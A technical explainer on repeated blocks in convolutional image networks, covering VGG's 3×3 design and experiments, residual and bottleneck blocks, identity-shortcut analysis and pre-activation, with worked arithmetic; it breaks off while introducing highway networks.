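# Repeated blocks in convolutional networks, from VGG to residual networks, and what they mean for analysing and modifying trained models

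## Convolution layers, channels and blocks

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to recognise images. It takes the pixel values of a picture, passes them through a sequence of layers, and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Each layer performs simple arithmetic with numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights using labelled examples.

Since the mid-2010s, most convolutional networks have consisted of many stacked copies of a block, a small group of layers. The copies share a layout, but training gives each its own weights. Two designs set this pattern. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a plain chain of small convolutions. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks, which add a shortcut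 that carries each block's input past its layers. Researchers have since deleted, edited and transplanted parts of such networks after training, partly to find out whether each block has a function of its own.

### Images, filters and channels

A colour image enters the network as an array of numbers whose three dimensions are height, width and colour. A 224×224 image has 150,528 numbers, arranged in three maps called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Deeper layers also output channels, often hundreds of them, but these no longer represent colours. The numbers in them are called activations.

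A convolution layer computes its output by sliding a small grid of weights, the filter, across its input. Here is a 3×3 patch of a single-channel image, with larger numbers for brighter pixels, beside a 3×3 filter:

```
  patch          filter
1  1  8        -1  0  1
1  2  9        -1  0  1
0  1  8        -1  0  1
```

Multiply each pixel by the weight in the same position and add up the nine products. The left column contributes −2, the middle column 0 and the right column 25, so the output at this position is 23. A patch of uniform brightness would give 0, and the mirror image of this patch would give −23. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges, with dark on the left and bright on the right. The layer then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum with the same nine weights, which is why one filter can detect the same edge anywhere in the picture. (Mathematicians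 would call this operation cross-correlation; a true convolution flips the filter first. Since training chooses the weights anyway, the difference has no practical effect.)

With several input channels, the filter has a separate grid for each, and the layer adds the results. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works through a case with two channels and 2×2 grids: one channel gives 19, the other 37, and the output is 56. So one filter always spans every input channel and always produces one output channel. A layer that outputs C_out channels needs C_out filters, and if its input has C_in channels and its grids measure k×k, the number of weights is

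k² · C_in · C_out

A 3×3 layer with 256 input channels and 384 output channels has 9 · 256 · 384 = 884,736 weights. Most layers also add a learned constant, called a bias, to each output channel. A larger image increases the amount of computation but not the number of weights, because the layer reuses the same weights at every position. On a 12×12 map, this layer performs about 127 million multiplications.

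The formula also covers k = 1. A 1×1 convolution mixes channels by multiplying the vector of C_in activations at each position by the same matrix to get C_out activations. It cannot detect an edge or any other spatial pattern, but it is the usual tool for connecting two parts of a network whose channel counts differ.

### ReLU, and why layers need it

Stacking convolutions gains nothing unless something nonlinear sits between them. Take two layers that each act on a single number. If one computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies by 3 and subtracts 4, the pair computes 6x − 1, which a single layer could have done. The same holds for matrices. A layer W₁x + b₁ followed by a layer with weights W₂ and bias b₂ gives

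W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again one matrix and one bias. Convolution is a linear operation too, so a hundred convolutions in a row would collapse in the same way.

The standard remedy is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative activation with zero. With ReLU between the two toy layers, the output is 6x − 1 when x is above −½ and −4 when x is below it. No single linear layer can produce the bend at x = −½. ReLU also helps training because its slope is 1 for all positive inputs and 0 only for negative ones, while the older S-shaped functions flatten out at both ends and leave the training procedure almost no slope to follow.

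### Stride, pooling and batch normalisation

Networks shrink their maps as they go deeper, either by moving the filter more than one pixel at a time or by pooling. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. Without padding, a k×k filter with stride s turns a map n pixels wide into one ⌊(n − k)/s⌋ + 1 pixels wide, so an 11×11 filter with stride 4 reduces 224 pixels to 54. Padding adds a border of zeros, which lets a 3×3 filter with stride 1 keep the map at its original size. Max-pooling has no weights and keeps only the largest activation in each small window, so a 2×2 window with stride 2 halves the height and width. Both methods of shrinking also enlarge the receptive field of later activations, which is the region of the original image that can affect them.

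Batch normalisation deals with a different problem. As training changes the weights of early layers, the scale and offset of the activations that reach later layers drift. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed standardising them at every step. Training handles images in small groups, or mini-batches, often of 128 or 256. For each channel, the layer takes the mean μ and variance σ² over all positions in all images of the mini-batch, and replaces each activation x with

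y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are a learned scale and shift, one pair per channel, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the values 2, 4, 6, 8 become roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34. The values 20, 40, 60, 80 become the same four numbers because the operation removes the scale, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Normalization Layers* points out. Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed this to steadier input distributions, but researchers still debate that explanation.

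After training, nobody wants the result for one image to depend on which other images happen to share its batch. The layer therefore switches to a fixed mean E[x] and variance Var[x] estimated from the training data, and the formula reduces to

y = a·x + b, with a = γ / √(Var[x] + ε) and b = β − a·E[x]

In a trained network, batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, and where it directly follows a convolution it can be folded into that convolution's weights. If someone modifies an early layer and this shifts the activations in later layers, these constants, a and b, stay the same. Part of the damage may therefore come from that mismatch rather than from losing what the early layer computed.

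### From the last map to a prediction

After the last block, residual networks apply global average pooling, which replaces each channel with the mean of its activations. In the 50-layer version by He and colleagues, the last maps measure 7×7 with 2,048 channels, so pooling produces 2,048 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every input has a weight to every output, turns these into one score per class. These scores, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by dividing e^z for each logit z by the sum of e^z over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the final layer is linear, raising the average of one channel by a given amount changes a given logit by the same amount for every image.

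Training starts from random weights. For each labelled image the network produces its probabilities, and a loss function measures the error, normally as minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class. In the three-class example the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. An algorithm called backpropagation then applies the chain rule, from the logits back to the first layer, to find how the loss would change with each weight w. Gradient descent nudges every weight the other way:

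w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the average loss over the mini-batch and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends on the layers in between only through the final logits, and no term in it specifies what any of them should compute.

### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and AlexNet

Two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, recur in this research. ImageNet holds over 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories, but the name usually refers to the subset used in an annual competition. That subset has 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and, in the 2012 edition, 100,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is popular because experiments on it take little compute.

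Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error, the competition's main measure, is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring ones. Random guessing on ImageNet would give a top-1 error of 99.9% and a top-5 error of 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, where papers normally report top-1 error, it would give 90%.

The network that made convolution the dominant approach to ImageNet was AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, entered in the 2012 competition. Their entry reached a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That figure averages the predictions of seven networks; a single one scored 18.2%. AlexNet has five convolution layers and three fully connected ones, about 60 million weights in all, and its convolutions follow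 no regular pattern:

| Convolution layer | Filter size | Stride | Output channels | Max-pooling after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11×11 | 4 | 96 | yes |
| 2 | 5×5 | 1 | 256 | yes |
| 3 | 3×3 | 1 | 384 | no |
| 4 | 3×3 | 1 | 384 | no |
| 5 | 3×3 | 1 | 256 | yes |

In a slightly simplified version of AlexNet, the fully connected layers hold 92% of the weights but do only 5% of the arithmetic, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. Designers can feasibly choose every filter size and channel count by hand for eight layers, but the same book's *Blocks, Bottlenecks, and Branches* argues that they need a rule for twenty or more.

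### Blocks, stages and two meanings of "modular"

A block is a small group of layers that the design repeats as a unit, and a stage is a run of blocks that share one spatial resolution and usually one channel count. In the 34-layer residual network, each block is a pair of 3×3 convolutions. An initial layer is followed by four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, with feature maps of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 and channel counts of 64, 128, 256 and 512, respectively. In VGG, a block is a few convolutions followed by pooling, so each stage has a single block.

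People call such networks modular, which can mean two things. A network is modular in design if it is built from repeated units. This is the sense in Manning's *Convnet architecture patterns*, a summary of a textbook chapter that recommends organising layers into reusable blocks and stacking them into a hierarchy. A network is modular in function if, after training, some part of it does an identifiable job and can be changed on its own without disrupting the rest. Modular design is visible in the source code before training, but only experiments on the trained weights can support a claim of modular function.

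Building a network from blocks does not guarantee that each block will have its own function. Gradient descent adjusts all the blocks together to lower one final loss, and it will spread a function over several blocks, or give one block several functions, if that lowers the loss. Similarly, a channel may not detect just one feature. According to the textbook's chapter on channels, training makes channels jointly useful, so an edge detector may correspond to "some direction in channel space", a weighted combination of many channels. Deleting one channel would then weaken the edge detector without removing it, and would probably disturb other features too.

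A division in the architecture sometimes matches a division in what the network learns. AlexNet was too big for the memory of a single graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each of two processors and let the halves exchange activations only at certain layers. After training, the first-layer filters on one processor were largely insensitive to colour, and those on the other were largely specific to it. This split appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights, though nobody had designed it. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute it to the restricted connections. That limits how far the example applies to successive blocks in a chain, because each block passes its entire output to the next.

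The same paper reports that removing any of the middle convolution layers lowers top-1 performance by about 2%. This is evidence that each of those layers matters to the result, but a layer can matter a good deal without having a function that anyone could name.

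## VGG: stacks of small convolutions

Simonyan and Zisserman, of the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford (hence VGG), wanted to measure how much depth alone contributes to accuracy. They fixed every other design choice with a few rules, then trained versions with 11 to 19 layers, counting only layers with weights.

### The design rules and VGG-16

Every convolution in VGG uses 3×3 filters, except in one version that tests 1×1 filters. The stride is 1, and one pixel of padding on each side keeps the maps the same size, so only pooling changes the resolution. The convolutions are grouped into five blocks, each ending with a 2×2 max-pooling layer with stride 2 that halves the height and width. The first block outputs 64 channels, and the number doubles from block to block until it reaches 512. Three fully connected layers follow, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. A ReLU follows every convolutional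 and fully connected layer except the last, whose outputs are the logits for the ImageNet classes.

Under these rules, the only thing left to choose is the number of convolutions in each block. Configuration D, better known as VGG-16, has two in each of the first two blocks and three in each of the others. The weights follow from the formula k² · C_in · C_out, and multiplying them by the number of positions in the map gives the arithmetic:

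| Part | Map size | Convolutions | Output channels | Weights (millions) | Multiplications (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 224×224 | 2 | 64 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| Block 2 | 112×112 | 2 | 128 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Block 3 | 56×56 | 3 | 256 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Block 4 | 28×28 | 3 | 512 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Block 5 | 14×14 | 3 | 512 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Fully connected 1 | – | – | 4,096 | 102.8 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 2 | – | – | 4,096 | 16.8 | 0.02 |
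| Fully connected 3 | – | – | 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.004 |

The last pooling layer outputs 512 maps of 7×7, or 25,088 numbers. The first fully connected layer has a weight from each of these to each of its 4,096 outputs, which makes 25,088 · 4,096 = 102,760,448 weights, about three quarters of the network's total. The three fully connected layers together have about 124 million weights, while the thirteen convolutional layers have only about 15 million. With biases, the total is 138,357,544, the same figure that the PyTorch software library lists for VGG-16.

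VGG-16's repeated blocks do nearly all of its computation with a tenth of its weights. The fully connected layers hold the other nine tenths but do less than 1% of the 15.5 billion multiplications, because they use each weight only once per image, while a convolution in block 1 uses each of its weights 50,176 times.

The doubling rule keeps the number of multiplications per layer steady. Halving the height and width leaves a quarter of the positions, and doubling both the input and output channels quadruples the multiplications at each one. A layer with equal input and output channels therefore takes 1.85 billion multiplications in each of the first four blocks. In block 5 it takes a quarter of that, because the height and width halve again but the channel count stays at 512.

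### Why three small filters instead of one large one

An activation after one 3×3 convolution depends on a 3×3 patch of the input. After a second convolution, it depends on a 3×3 patch of the first layer's output, and the activations at the edge of that patch depend on input pixels one step further out. Each layer therefore adds one pixel on every side. If rₙ is the width of the receptive field after n layers, then

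r₀ = 1 and rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + 2, so rₙ = 2n + 1

Two stacked 3×3 convolutions cover 5×5 pixels of their input, and three cover 7×7. Before the first pooling, each layer adds two image pixels to the width of the receptive field. After it, neighbouring activations lie two image pixels apart, so each layer adds four pixels, and after the next pooling each adds eight. The receptive field of VGG-16's last convolution is 196 pixels wide. Without pooling, the network's thirteen convolutions would reach only 27.

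A single 7×7 layer has the same receptive field as three 3×3 layers, but it needs more weights. With C channels going in and coming out at every step, the counts are

3 · (3² · C²) = 27C² for the stack, and 7² · C² = 49C² for the single layer

which is 81% more. At C = 512 that means 12.8 million weights instead of 7.1 million. Simonyan and Zisserman describe the stack as a 7×7 filter under a constraint, since it has to factor into 3×3 pieces, and they expect the constraint to reduce overfitting. The stack also contains three ReLUs where the single layer has one. Without the two extra ReLUs, the stack could compute nothing that a 7×7 layer could not.

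Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, tested the extra ReLU separately. They worked with Google's Inception networks, whose blocks run filters of several sizes side by side, and split large convolutions into pairs of smaller ones. Top-1 accuracy settled at 77.2% with a ReLU after both layers of a pair and at 76.2% with a purely linear first layer. The ReLU also did better in their other control experiments. The one-point difference is modest, but it supports this part of the argument for VGG.

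The 2n + 1 rule gives the same receptive field size for both designs, but in the stack, pixels near the edge of that field have little influence on the output. With three 3×3 layers, the seven pixels along one dimension have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the output. In two dimensions, the centre pixel has 7 · 7 = 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. If all weights are equal, the centre pixel therefore has 49 times as much influence as a corner pixel, whereas in a single 7×7 layer with equal weights they have the same influence.

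Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out the general case. They measured a pixel's influence by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. As layers accumulate, the influence approaches a bell curve around the centre, and for n layers of k×k filters with equal weights its standard deviation is

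√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

This gives about 1.4 pixels for three 3×3 layers and 2 pixels for one 7×7 layer. The curve widens with the square root of depth, while the formal receptive field grows in proportion to depth, so a deeper stack uses a smaller share of its formal field. The derivation assumes equal or random weights, but Luo and colleagues found that training enlarges the effective region, and shrinking the maps along the way enlarges it too.

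### What the comparisons found

Simonyan and Zisserman trained all their versions in the same way and measured the error on ImageNet's validation images. These are the results when they scaled the shorter side of every image to 256 pixels:

| Version | Convolutions in blocks 1 to 5 | Layers with weights | Weights (millions) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 11 | 133 | 29.6% | 10.4% |
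| A with local response normalisation | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 11 | 133 | 29.7% | 10.5% |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 13 | 133 | 28.7% | 9.9% |
| C (last layer of blocks 3 to 5 is 1×1) | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 16 | 134 | 28.1% | 9.4% |
| D (VGG-16) | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 16 | 138 | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| E (VGG-19) | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 19 | 144 | 27.3% | 9.0% |

From A to D, the top-1 error falls by 2.6 points while the total number of weights rises by only 4%. The total rises so little because most of the weights are in the fully connected layers, which are identical in all versions. D has 60% more convolution weights than A and does twice as much arithmetic, so the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of added computation.

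Local response normalisation, a step used in AlexNet, scales down an activation when neighbouring channels are strongly active at the same position. It did not improve results and used more memory and time, so Simonyan and Zisserman left it out of the deeper versions.

C and D have the same depth and the same number of ReLUs, but three layers that are 1×1 in C are 3×3 in D, and D's error is 1.1 points lower. C's error is 0.6 points lower than that of B, which lacks those three layers. Simonyan and Zisserman conclude that an extra nonlinearity helps and that spatial context also helps. However, D's larger filters also add over four million weights, so comparing C with D does not isolate the effect of spatial context. The benefit of extra nonlinearity did not carry over to two networks designed by He and Sun. In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014), they inserted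 a 1×1 layer after each of the small convolutions, and top-1 error rose from 35.7% to 37.8% in one network and from 34.5% to 36.9% in the other. They attributed the increase to excessive depth.

The most direct test of small filters replaces each pair of 3×3 layers in B with a single 5×5 layer, which has the same receptive field. The resulting network has five convolutions instead of ten, and its top-1 error was "7% higher" than B's. Simonyan and Zisserman do not specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase, which would be about two points on an error near 29%. If the shallow network kept B's channel counts, it had more convolution weights than B (10.9 million against 9.4 million), because a 5×5 layer has fewer weights than the pair it replaces only in the early blocks, where the channel count increases. In that case, B's lower error did not come from having more weights,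 though B did about a fifth more arithmetic.

He and Sun removed that last advantage by changing layers only in ways that kept the total computation nearly constant. They started from a network with five convolution layers and a top-1 error of 37.4%. Replacing its one 5×5 layer with two 3×3 layers cut the error to 35.0%. This is better evidence for the VGG design than VGG's own experiments, because the deeper network used almost no extra computation. The error fell further, to 33.8%, when He and Sun used 2×2 filters everywhere after the first layer, which allowed eleven convolutions for the same computation, so the tests don't favour 3×3 in particular. Simonyan and Zisserman had chosen 3×3 because it is the smallest filter with a centre, a left and right, and an up and down. A 2×2 filter has no centre pixel, so symmetrical padding can't keep the map the same size, and He and Sun had to pad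 every second layer to compensate. This inconvenience probably did more than accuracy to make 3×3 the standard.

In the 2014 ImageNet competition, an ensemble of seven VGG networks came second with a top-5 error of 7.3%, behind GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, with 6.7%. Simonyan and Zisserman later reported an error of 7.0% for a single VGG network and 7.9% for a single GoogLeNet. VGG's uniform layout made it easier to modify, but Szegedy and colleagues point out that this simple design requires a lot of computation.

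### What later networks kept and dropped

Residual networks follow most of VGG's rules. Kaiming He and colleagues used mostly 3×3 filters, gave all layers at one resolution the same number of filters, and doubled that number whenever the resolution halved, explicitly to keep the time per layer constant. Between stages, they replaced pooling with convolutions of stride 2.

Residual networks replaced VGG's large fully connected layers with global average pooling and a single fully connected layer. In the 34-layer residual network, this layer maps 512 channels to 1,000 classes, so it has 512,000 weights, compared with 124 million in VGG's fully connected layers. The 34-layer network also needs only 3.6 billion multiply-adds, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, because it has fewer filters at each resolution. On 56×56 maps, for example, it uses 64 channels where VGG uses 256.

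The preference for 3×3 filters lasted until about 2022. *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023) traces it to VGG's popularity and reports that 7×7 filters consistently outperform 3×3 ones in ConvNeXt, a later convolutional design. ConvNeXt's large filters are depthwise, meaning each one covers a single channel instead of all of them. A 7×7 depthwise layer needs only 49C weights, so the comparison between 27C² and 49C² no longer applies. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) uses 31×31 filters and justifies them with Luo and colleagues' finding that the effective receptive field grows in proportion to filter size but only with the square root of depth.

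These designs still use small filters. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) found that nine blocks with 13×13 filters were enough in the main stage, and recommended 3×3 filters for any further blocks. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 filters with 3×3 ones. RepVGG also returned to a plain chain of 3×3 layers, formed after training by merging parallel branches.

PyTorch lists an accuracy of 71.6% on ImageNet's validation images for its VGG-16. It lists 84.1% for a version of the later ConvNeXt network that needs about as much computation, 15.4 billion operations per image. Part of the gap comes from better training methods, since PyTorch's VGG-16 weights come from a simplified training procedure.

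### Where added depth stopped helping

VGG's error levelled off at 19 layers. When the training images had a fixed size, the 19-layer network E did slightly worse than the 16-layer network D. When Simonyan and Zisserman varied the size at random, the two were almost equal, at 25.5% for E and 25.6% for D. Varying the size reduced D's error by 1.4 points, more than adding three layers did under either procedure. Simonyan and Zisserman thought that deeper networks might still help on larger datasets.

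Getting the deeper versions to train at all was a separate difficulty. Version A trained from random weights, but the others risked stalling. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper that preceded their residual networks by some months, worked out why. During backpropagation, a 3×3 layer with d filters multiplies the variance of the gradient by

½ · 9d · σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's random starting weights, and the ½ appears because ReLU blocks the gradient at about half of the activations. The gradient keeps its size if σ = √(2/(9d)), which is 0.059 for 64 filters and 0.021 for 512. With σ = 0.01 in every layer, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 5.9 in a layer with 64 filters and by 2.1 in one with 512. Between the tenth convolution of version B and the second, the factors multiply to about 17,000, so the early layers barely learn.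 (Simonyan and Zisserman give 0.01 as the variance, which would make σ equal to 0.1, but He and colleagues take it to be the standard deviation.)

Simonyan and Zisserman got around the problem by reusing parts of a trained network. They trained A first, then copied its weights into the first four convolutions and the three fully connected layers of each deeper version before training it. The layers in between started with random weights. This is an early case of moving layers from one network to another, but it is weak evidence that those layers had a function of their own. The copied layers kept training at the full learning rate, so they only had to be a better starting point than random weights. After submitting the paper, Simonyan and Zisserman found that the transfer was unnecessary if the variance of the random weights was scaled properly.

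Using their own scaling rule, He and colleagues trained 22-layer and 30-layer networks from scratch. Both converged, but the 30-layer network had a top-1 error of 38.6%, compared with 33.8% for a 14-layer network of the same design. They suggested that their method of adding depth might be wrong, or that the task might not be complex enough to need the extra layers.

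## The residual block and why it made depth usable

### Degradation

The 30-layer network that did worse than a 14-layer one is an example of what the residual-network paper calls degradation. Beyond some depth, adding layers to a plain network raises its error on both training and new images. This differs from overfitting, in which training error falls while validation error rises.

Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, both built by VGG's rules but with fewer filters. On ImageNet, the 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.94% and the 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also had a higher training error throughout the run, and the problem remained when they trained for three times as many steps. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer plain network ended with an error above 60%.

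This is odd because a 34-layer network could make the same predictions as the trained 18-layer network if it consisted of those 18 layers plus 16 that copy their input. A 3×3 convolution copies its input if the filter for each output channel has a 1 at the centre for the matching input channel and zeros everywhere else. Batch normalisation can undo its own rescaling through γ and β, and ReLU leaves the copies unchanged because activations that have already passed through a ReLU are never negative. The 34-layer design can therefore reach a training error at least as low as the 18-layer network's, but gradient descent does not find such a solution in practice.

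### Inside the residual block

A residual block makes copying the default. Its output is

y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F(x) the output of the layers inside it, the residual branch. If the best output for the block is H(x), a plain block has to produce H(x) itself, while the branch only has to produce the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x. To change an activation from 5.0 to 5.2, the branch supplies 0.2. To change nothing, it needs only weights of zero.

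In the first stage of the 34-layer residual network, x consists of 64 maps of 56×56. The block processes them in four steps:

1. A 3×3 convolution with 64 filters, followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU.
2. A second 3×3 convolution with 64 filters, followed by batch normalisation only. This gives F(x).
3. The addition of x, channel by channel and position by position.
4. A ReLU on the sum.

Leaving out normalisation and biases, the block computes ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) + x). The branch needs at least two layers for the shortcut to add much. With one layer, the sum before the final ReLU would be W₁x + x = (W₁ + I)x, where I is the identity matrix, and a layer without a shortcut can also compute that.

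The shortcut has no weights and costs one addition per activation, which allows a fair comparison between plain and residual networks of the same size:

| Layers | Plain, top-1 error | Residual, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts speed up early training but hardly affect the final error. At 34 layers, they reduce it by 3.5 points, which makes the deeper network better than the shallower one. The depth at which shortcuts start to improve accuracy probably varies with the task and the training procedure, since *ResNet* (2025) reports higher validation accuracy with shortcuts in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

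F(x) and x can only be added if they have the same shape. At the start of a new stage, the branch halves the resolution and doubles the number of channels, so the shortcut must change the shape of x to match. It can keep every second position in each direction and fill the additional channels with zeros, which needs no weights. Alternatively, a projection shortcut uses a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 to turn, for example, 64 channels into 128. In the 34-layer network, the error was 25.03% with zero-padding, 24.52% with projections at the three stage changes, and 24.19% with projections in every block. Kaiming He and colleagues judged these differences too small to justify projections in every block, and kept them only where the shape changes.

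The type of shortcut affects how comparable channels in different blocks are. With an identity shortcut, channel 17 of the output is channel 17 of the input plus a change, so the blocks of a stage read from and write to the same set of channels. A projection shortcut mixes the channels, so channel numbers before and after it no longer correspond.

### Bottleneck blocks and greater depth

For networks of 50 layers and more, He and colleagues used a cheaper block to save training time. This bottleneck block reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution, applies the 3×3 convolution to the reduced set, and restores the original number with another 1×1 convolution. With 256 channels reduced to 64, the weights are

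- 1×1, from 256 to 64 channels: 256 · 64 = 16,384
- 3×3, from 64 to 64 channels: 9 · 64 · 64 = 36,864
- 1×1, from 64 to 256 channels: 64 · 256 = 16,384

or 69,632 in total. Two 3×3 layers on all 256 channels would need 2 · 9 · 256² = 1,179,648, about 17 times as many. The bottleneck block is even slightly smaller than the two-layer block on 64 channels, which has 73,728 weights, although its shortcut carries four times as many channels. The price is that the 3×3 convolution sees only 64 mixtures of the 256 channels. A projection shortcut from 256 to 256 channels would add 65,536 weights and nearly double the block, so the savings depend on identity shortcuts.

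Swapping every block of the 34-layer network for a bottleneck block gives 50 layers, and the deeper versions add more blocks, mainly in the third stage. All the networks below use projections only where the shape changes:

| Layers | Blocks in stages 1 to 4 | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.6 | 24.52% |
| 50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.8 | 22.85% |
| 101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 7.6 | 21.75% |
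| 152 | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 11.3 | 21.43% |

The step from 34 to 50 layers also changes the type of block and the number of channels, so depth may not account for all of that gain. From 50 layers on, only the number of blocks changes. The error keeps falling, though going from 101 to 152 layers lowers it by only 0.3 points. Even the 152-layer network does less arithmetic than VGG-16. An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%, less than half the VGG ensemble's error a year earlier.

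Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10. Its training error fell below 0.1%, so gradient descent could still train a network that deep, but its test error was 7.93%, against 6.43% for the best of five 110-layer networks. They attributed the difference to overfitting, because the larger network has 19.4 million weights and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

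### Why the shortcut should leave its input alone

A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the shortcut does across many blocks. Suppose there is no ReLU after the addition. Block l then computes xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ), and the next block gives xₗ₊₂ = xₗ + F(xₗ) + F(xₗ₊₁). Continuing to any later block L,

x_L = xₗ + Σ F(xᵢ), summed over i from l to L − 1

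The network therefore passes along a running sum, the residual stream, and each block adds one term to it. The terms are not independent, since each F(xᵢ) depends on everything that earlier blocks have added. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss E:

∂E/∂xₗ = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂xₗ Σ F(xᵢ))

Because of the 1, the gradient at block L reaches block l without passing through any weights. To cancel it, the second term would have to equal −1 for every image in the mini-batch, which is unlikely.

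In a toy example, ten blocks each act on a single number, and each block's branch has a slope of 0.1. Without shortcuts, the ten slopes multiply to 10⁻¹⁰. With shortcuts, each block has a slope of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the product is about 2.6. Over 54 blocks the product would be about 172, so shortcuts protect against vanishing gradients but not against growing ones.

If the shortcut multiplies its input by a constant λ, the 1 in the formula becomes a product of λs. For λ = 0.5 and 54 blocks, that is about 6 · 10⁻¹⁷. He and colleagues tried this and other changes in a 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks. These are median test errors on CIFAR-10 over five runs, where g is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1:

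| Shortcut carries | Branch adds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| x | F(x) | 6.61% |
| nothing (plain network) | F(x) | over 20% |
| 0.5x | F(x) | over 20% |
| 0.5x | 0.5F(x) | 12.35% |
| x with half of its values randomly set to zero in training | F(x) | over 20% |
| 1×1 convolution of x | F(x) | 12.22% |
| (1 − g)x, with g near 0.5 at the start | F(x) | 12.86% |
| (1 − g)x, with g near 0 at the start | F(x) | 6.91% |
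| (1 − g)x, with g near 0 at the start | g · F(x) | 8.70% |

A 1×1 convolution could learn to copy its input exactly, so a network with such shortcuts can represent everything the standard one can. Its training error was still higher, which points to a problem with optimisation. Depth also matters, since projections on every shortcut had given the lowest error of the three options in the 34-layer network, which has 16 blocks.

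### Post-activation and pre-activation

The derivation assumes that nothing follows the addition, but the 2015 block applies a ReLU there and cuts off negative sums. The 2016 paper moves normalisation and ReLU into the branch, ahead of each convolution:

```
post-activation (2015):  conv, BN, ReLU, conv, BN, add x, ReLU
pre-activation (2016):   BN, ReLU, conv, BN, ReLU, conv, add x
```

With the pre-activation block, the sum formula holds exactly within a stage. The network needs one extra activation step after its last block, because nothing else would process the final sum before pooling. The test errors on CIFAR-10 were:

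| Layers | Post-activation | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| 164 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| 1,001 | 7.61% | 4.92% |

At 1,001 layers, the post-activation network did worse than the 110-layer one, and its training error fell very slowly at first. The pre-activation version trained quickly and had the lowest error in the table. The ReLU does less harm in shallower networks because training soon adjusts the weights so that most sums stay positive. (It still complicates attempts to divide a prediction into contributions from each block.)

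Easier optimisation does not fully explain the improvement. The 164-layer pre-activation network finished with a slightly higher training loss than its post-activation counterpart but a lower test error. He and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation regularises the pre-activation version more strongly. Every convolution in a pre-activation block receives normalised input, whereas a post-activation block adds its normalised branch output to the shortcut and passes the sum to the next convolution without normalising it. On ImageNet, pre-activation reduced top-1 error from 21.3% to 21.1% at 152 layers and from 21.8% to 20.7% at 200. The 200-layer post-activation network had a lower training error than the 152-layer one, so its higher top-1 error was due to overfitting.

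Moving the final ReLU to just before the addition also keeps the stream free of other operations, but it raised the error to 7.84% at 110 layers. The branch can then never output a negative number, so the activations in the stream can only grow.

### Highway networks and the dispute over credit

Connections that skip layers go back decades. The closest precursor of the residual block appeared in May 2015, seven months before the residual-network paper, when Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, described layers that compute

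y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

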